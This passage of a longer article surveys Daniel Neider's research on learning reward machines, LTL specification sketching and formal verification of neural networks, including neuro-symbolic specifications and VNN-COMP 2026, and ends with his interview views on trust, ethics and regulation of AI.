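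#### Noisy rewards

The 2020 method requires exact rewards. Corazza, Gavran and Neider removed this restriction in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a shorter version of which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022. In one example, an agent has to find equipment, mine gold or platinum and take it to a market where prices fluctuate. The same trip may earn 0.95 one day and 1 the next. No ordinary reward machine can produce both values from the same events, so the solver either finds no machine or builds a huge one that reproduces the noise.

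In a stochastic reward machine, each transition has a probability distribution over rewards. The algorithm accepts a machine if every observed reward lies within a fixed distance of the expected one. It does not need the exact distributions, because two machines with the same expected rewards lead to the same best policy. In two case studies, it did better than methods that ignore noise and than a simple attempt to average it out. But it requires a known limit on the noise, and the noise must not hide the difference between two rewards. It cannot reliably distinguish a reward that varies between 0.1 and 0.2 from one that varies between 0 and 1.

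#### Machines without labels

Ordinary reward machines need labels such as "has reached the office", and the user has to program a function that produces them from the raw state of the environment, such as the agent's coordinates. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, replaced the labels with formulas about the state itself, for example "x is at least 2 and less than 3". Their algorithm, LSRM, learns the machine during training in much the same way as the 2020 method. In one version the user supplies the formulas, and in the other the user supplies only a template, such as a rectangular region, and the solver finds its boundaries.

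They tested LSRM in two kinds of environment:

- **Office World** is a floor plan of 15 by 11 squares, which also has a version with continuous coordinates. In one task the agent visits two offices in a fixed order and returns to its starting point, earning 1, 2 and 10 points for the three stages. In another it visits three corners in order.
- **Mountain Car** is a standard test that they modified. The car has to climb the right-hand mountain, almost stop in the valley and then climb the left-hand one.

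On the grid, both versions of LSRM learned optimal policies. In the continuous environments, where LSRM relies on neural networks and has no guarantee of reaching the optimum, the policies were good but not optimal. Ordinary Q-learning did badly, but it has no memory and could not have learned such tasks. DQN, a method based on neural networks, is a more informative comparison because it received the last 100 states as input, and it still did badly.

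The learned machines are readable and mostly correct. For the office task on the grid, they gave the same rewards as the true machine in every situation that could occur. With continuous coordinates and a template, the learned boundaries of the first office were off by at most about 0.002. The user still has to choose a suitable template and fix the number of formulas per state in advance. All the test environments were small, so it is unclear how well the approach works when the state is, say, a camera image.

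### Logic sketching

Neider closed his 2022 habilitation thesis with a research programme in three parts. For systems that contain AI, he wants to divide the overall specification into one for each component and verify each component with a specialised tool. He also plans a general framework for automatically constructing systems with machine-learning components. The third part is "logic sketching", in which an engineer would write the parts of a specification that are easy to formalise and leave the rest blank. A tool would then fill the gaps, asking for examples where necessary.

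*Specification sketching for Linear Temporal Logic* (Lutz, Neider and Roy, 2022) lets an engineer leave out operators or whole subformulas. A first version dates from the same month as the thesis, and the final version appeared in 2023. Suppose every request p should eventually receive an answer q, but the engineer can only write G(p → ?). The example of allowed behaviour is "request, pause, answer", repeated forever, and the example of forbidden behaviour is a single request followed by nothing. The smallest completion that fits both examples is F q, which gives the intended formula G(p → F q).

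Some sketches have no completion that fits the examples. The paper's introduction accidentally includes such a case, using the same sketch, G(p → ?), with "q forever" as the forbidden behaviour. That behaviour contains no requests, so it satisfies the sketch whatever fills the blank, and no completion can exclude it. The mistake does not affect the method.

Lutz and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always determine whether a completion exists and that the problem is in NP, which means that a positive answer can be checked quickly given a suitable certificate. They also built two algorithms that find completions. The first reduces the task to ordinary LTL learning. The second extends the 2018 algorithm, and in their tests it was faster and found smaller formulas. Both need all the examples at the start, so they do not yet support the dialogue between engineer and tool that Neider envisaged.

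## Verifying neural networks, and his public views on AI

The specifications in the previous section describe signals that are on or off. A network that reads camera images receives thousands of pixel values, and a requirement that fits in one English sentence may have no usable formula. Much of Neider's work on neural networks is therefore about how to state a requirement as well as how to prove that a network meets it.

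### What verification means for a neural network

A trained neural network is a fixed calculation. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Verifying a network means proving that this calculation has a stated property for every input in a given set.

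Researchers often study local robustness. Tiny changes to an image can make a network give an entirely different answer, and local robustness rules this out around one chosen input x:

for every x′: if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

Here f(x) is the label the network gives to x, d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed. For images, d is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, as in the definition used in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The property covers only inputs near x and does not require f(x) to be the right label.

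Testing can disprove local robustness but cannot prove it. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard image collection, has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only three values, there would be more than 10³⁷⁴ images to test, and the formula allows every value in between. The inputs that break the property may be extremely rare, so a million successful tests could miss them all.

A proof covers a whole range of inputs at once. Take a toy network with one input x and two neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). It outputs a + b and answers "safe" if this is below 1.5. At x = 0 the output is 0, so the answer is "safe". To check whether the answer is the same for every x between −1 and 1, a verifier first makes a rough estimate. Each neuron is at most 1, so the output is at most 2, which doesn't prove that it stays below 1.5. The verifier then considers two cases. If x is at least 0, b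 is 0 and a is at most 1. If x is negative, a is 0 and b is at most 1. The output is therefore never more than 1, so the network is robust on this range.

This method is called branch and bound, and the leading tools use it. In the worst case, every ReLU neuron doubles the number of cases, so 30 neurons could produce about a billion. The tools depend on estimates tight enough to make most splits unnecessary.

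Neider's early work in this area dealt with autoencoders and recurrent networks. In 2020 Benedikt Böing, Roy, Müller and Neider published a method for verifying autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. RC Trust lists their verification tool, QUGA, among his software. In 2021 he and a larger team verified recurrent networks by learning a finite automaton that imitates the network and analysing the automaton instead.

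### A second network in the specification

Robustness fits into a short formula because it only compares the network's answers with each other. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) consider a harder requirement, that a self-driving car must slow down when a stop sign appears. A formula over pixels would have to cover every position, shape, angle and colour of a sign. They point out that anyone who could write such a formula would not need machine learning, because the formula itself could recognise the signs.

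Their solution is to train a second network, g, only to recognise stop signs, and to use it in the specification. The network to be verified, f, receives a camera image x and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". The requirement becomes:

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

In their specification language, a property has a condition on the inputs, the calculations of the networks and a condition on the results:

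{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The first condition ensures that both networks receive the same image. Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. They call the approach neuro-symbolic verification because it combines neural networks with symbolic logic.

Existing solvers can check such a property after a translation in four steps:

1. Give every neuron in both networks a variable, and write a constraint that computes its value from the neurons before it.
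2. Combine these constraints into one formula, which describes both calculations exactly.
3. Add the condition on the inputs and the opposite of the condition on the results. For the stop sign, this means that g answers "yes" and f does not answer "decelerate".
4. Ask the solver for an image that satisfies everything. As with ordinary programs, the property is proved if there is none.

A second network only adds more constraints of the same kind. Xie and colleagues built their prototype on Marabou, an existing solver for neural networks, and barely had to change its core. (Their main theorem has "satisfiable" where it should have "unsatisfiable", but they describe the method correctly elsewhere.)

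Specification networks can also exclude meaningless images from verification. An autoencoder trained on real data reconstructs familiar images more accurately than strange ones, so the specification can require a property only for images that the autoencoder reconstructs with a small error.

### The experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the prototype on the MNIST digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs. They checked three properties with various settings and repeated everything with five sets of networks, which made 2,200 tasks:

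| Property | Tasks | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If g recognises a class, f outputs that class | 100 | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved every time |
| If an image resembles the training data, f classifies it with high confidence | 2,000 | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| f and g give almost the same results on every input | 100 | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

The prototype answered all but one task within the 30-minute limit on a computer with 8 GB of memory, but only 50 of the answers were proofs. The many counterexamples are not surprising, because nobody had trained the networks to satisfy these properties. Xie and colleagues suspect that the 50 proofs succeeded because the traffic-sign images were only 16 by 16 pixels. The networks were also tiny, with at most 105 neurons between input and output. The experiments served their purpose of showing that the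 translation works, but they provide little evidence of how the prototype would perform on realistic networks.

The counterexamples are the more useful result. Without the autoencoder, the original Marabou often returned random noise, and none of the images that the researchers could identify looked like a digit from the collection. With the autoencoder, they obtained images that resembled real digits, from which a developer can learn much more about what to fix.

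### When the second network is wrong

The proof shows that f slows the car down whenever g detects a stop sign, but not necessarily whenever there is one. If a branch half covers a sign and g misses it, the specification requires nothing for that image, so f can pass verification even if the car drives on. If g never detected a stop sign, every network would pass. False detections are less dangerous. If g classifies a red advertisement as a stop sign, f must brake for the advertisement too, or the verification fails.

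Xie and colleagues prove nothing about g, but they recommend training it on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. This makes sense because the verifier can overlook a missed sign and the car also fail to brake for it only if both networks miss it. If only f misses the sign, the verifier can find the image as a counterexample, and if only g misses it, the car still brakes. Different training should make shared errors rarer but cannot rule them out, and both networks may well miss a sign that is hard to see.

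They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. Experts could then examine one network thoroughly instead of a different one from every manufacturer. But a flaw in the reference network would affect every product tested against it.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which covers a related method by other researchers, acknowledges the same limitation and notes that people can inspect a counterexample to see which network is at fault. This helps when verification fails, but a successful proof leaves no counterexample, and an overlooked sign is most dangerous then. Any specification can omit something, as the sorting example at the start showed, but gaps in g are harder to notice than gaps in a formula that an expert can read, because they are hidden in the network's weights.

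### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the ranking of 13 tools in an annual competition. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool, came first. One of the organisers is Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University. He and Neider organised a conference track on verifying neural networks in 2023.

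The problems vary widely in size:

| Task | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | Fully connected | 4,000 | 30 |
| Detecting aircraft collisions | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying small photographs | Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Recognising traffic signs | Convolutional, with simplified weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 |
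| Generating road images | Convolutional or vision transformer | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| Classifying large photographs | Convolutional | 138 million | 150,000 |

A problem's inclusion does not mean that any tool solved it. The number of parameters can also overstate a problem's difficulty, because some tasks for the network with 138 million parameters change only a single pixel, and the image generators have only five inputs. Still, the field has moved well beyond the 2022 experiments, in which no network had more than about 17,000 weights.

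The competition has also moved closer to Neider's idea. Its old specification format could not express properties involving several networks, but a version released in 2026 can. In the image-generation task, one network produces a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks whether the two distances agree, so this guarantee, too, depends on how accurate the second network is.

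Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, remain difficult to verify. The two transformers that classify small photographs have only two or three layers, and their designers shrank them and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. They classify about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The task is to prove that an image's label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. A language model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, has over 13,000 times as many parameters as the larger of these two.

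Language models are also hard to verify because they generate text over many steps. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) points out that standard verifiers check only a single pass through a network. It proposes following the likely continuations, discarding the unlikely ones and bounding the resulting error. *NNV3* (2026) describes a tool that now covers video, three-dimensional images and graphs, and that offers probabilistic guarantees where exact proofs would take too much computation. Nobody is close to proving that any of the most capable language models behaves acceptably on every prompt. Such a proof would also need a definition of "acceptably", and using a second network to judge the answers would raise the same problem as the stop-sign detector.

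Neider's own project on chemical plants is more limited. According to RC Trust, it develops verification methods for anomaly detectors that process sequences, including recurrent networks and transformers.

In a talk at the University of California, Irvine, on 28 August 2025, Neider planned to show how generative AI can improve verification results. His abstract does not explain how. A verifier can check proof steps that an AI suggests, as with the invariants in ICE learning, but a mistake in a specification written by the AI could lead to a valid proof of the wrong property.

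### The interview with Barbara Steffen

Neider gave his broadest account of his views on AI in an interview with Barbara Steffen of METAFrame Technologies, published in 2025 in a volume of 30 such conversations. The text, Neider and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Daniel Neider*, does not date the interview, but it almost certainly took place in October 2023. Steffen asks about the presentations of "the last few days", and AISoLA's *Preface* (2025) says that she conducted 23 interviews over five days at the AISoLA conference and five more online later. The editors' summary cites web pages consulted in August 2024, so the conference must have been the 2023 one, held on Crete from 23 to 28 October (AISoLA, *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality*, 2023). Interviewees could edit their transcripts, so some of the wording may be later.

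In 2023, Neider said he wanted AI to become as reliable as current hardware and software. That standard is high but short of perfection, since conventional systems often have defects too, as he noted in the abstract of his 2025 talk. He also asked Steffen whether AI has to be perfect or whether it is enough to match or surpass humans, but he left the question open. The answer matters for his field because statistics could show that a system makes fewer mistakes than people, but only a proof can rule out a particular mistake in every case.

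#### Trust

In 2023, Neider doubted that trust has much influence on whether people adopt AI, although he thought it should. He said that if a technology is helpful enough, people may use it without worrying, and he included himself: "if technology is convenient and valuable, I rarely question it".

This is compatible with "trust through understanding", the motto he gave in an undated article in TU Dortmund's research magazine, written after he moved to the university in late 2022, although the two seem at odds. His working hypothesis in the article was that it is difficult to trust a system without knowing exactly how it works. The motto is about how trust should arise, while the interview is about what people actually do. They also concern different groups, since his group's fact sheets are for engineers, who have more reason than ordinary users to ask how a system works.

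A survey at the conference supports his doubt. Steffen, Lee and Steffen (2025) report in *Let's Talk AI* that 61.1 per cent of respondents did not trust AI applications, yet 63.2 per cent used them often or always. The survey had just over 40 responses from people at an AI conference, so it is weak evidence about the general public.

#### Ethics

Asked in 2023 how to ensure the ethical use of AI, Neider replied that philosophers were probably best placed to define it. But he criticised companies for developing AI systems, releasing them and seeing what happens, which he called "arguably not an ethical approach". He wanted AI to be designed with ethics and trustworthiness in mind from the start. He said his group could provide the technical tools, but society had to decide the ethical requirements.

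Neider distinguishes defining fairness from verifying it. One definition, which Xie and colleagues write as a formula, requires a network to give the same output for two inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex or race. A verifier can check this, but a network that satisfies it could still disadvantage a group indirectly, for instance by using postcodes that correlate with race. A verifier cannot decide whether that is acceptable. Neider told Steffen that there are many definitions of fairness and that his group does not mainly try to devise them, but can check a network automatically once somebody has formalised one.

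In 2023 he was also working with colleagues at TU Darmstadt on reinforcement learning that would better align autonomous agents with human ethical values, but it was too early for results. He saw a huge obstacle in the lack of a solid notion of how AI systems should behave, which is again the problem of the missing specification.

#### Work, education and regulation

Steffen asked Neider to rate the future capabilities of AI on a scale from 1, for systems like ChatGPT, to 10, for general AI that surpasses humans. Neider said in 2023 that he did not know, but that "a 7 or an 8 seems likely", and gave no date. He was convinced that there would be AI systems the average user could not distinguish from humans, and he saw little difference between such a system and a truly general AI.

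Neider expected something between utopia and dystopia in the short to medium term, and was uncertain about the long term. He expected some people to become very wealthy and many to become more productive, while others would lose their jobs and have to learn entirely new skills. He compared this to a new industrial revolution and said society should consider how to soften the "drastic transformation" likely in the next 10 to 15 years (by about 2033 to 2038). He was cautiously optimistic about schools and leaned towards letting pupils use ChatGPT under close teacher supervision, but was unsure what to recommend for homework.

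Neider also said in 2023 that the success of AI in Europe would depend on whether its regulation is smart, but he did not say which rules he considered smart. The closest he has come to a concrete proposal is the 2022 paper's suggestion that regulators could provide reference networks.

In their summary, Steffen and colleagues list Neider among those who want regulation to prevent misuse and dystopian outcomes. This goes further than the published interview, where he links regulation only to Europe's progress in AI and takes no position on catastrophic risks.
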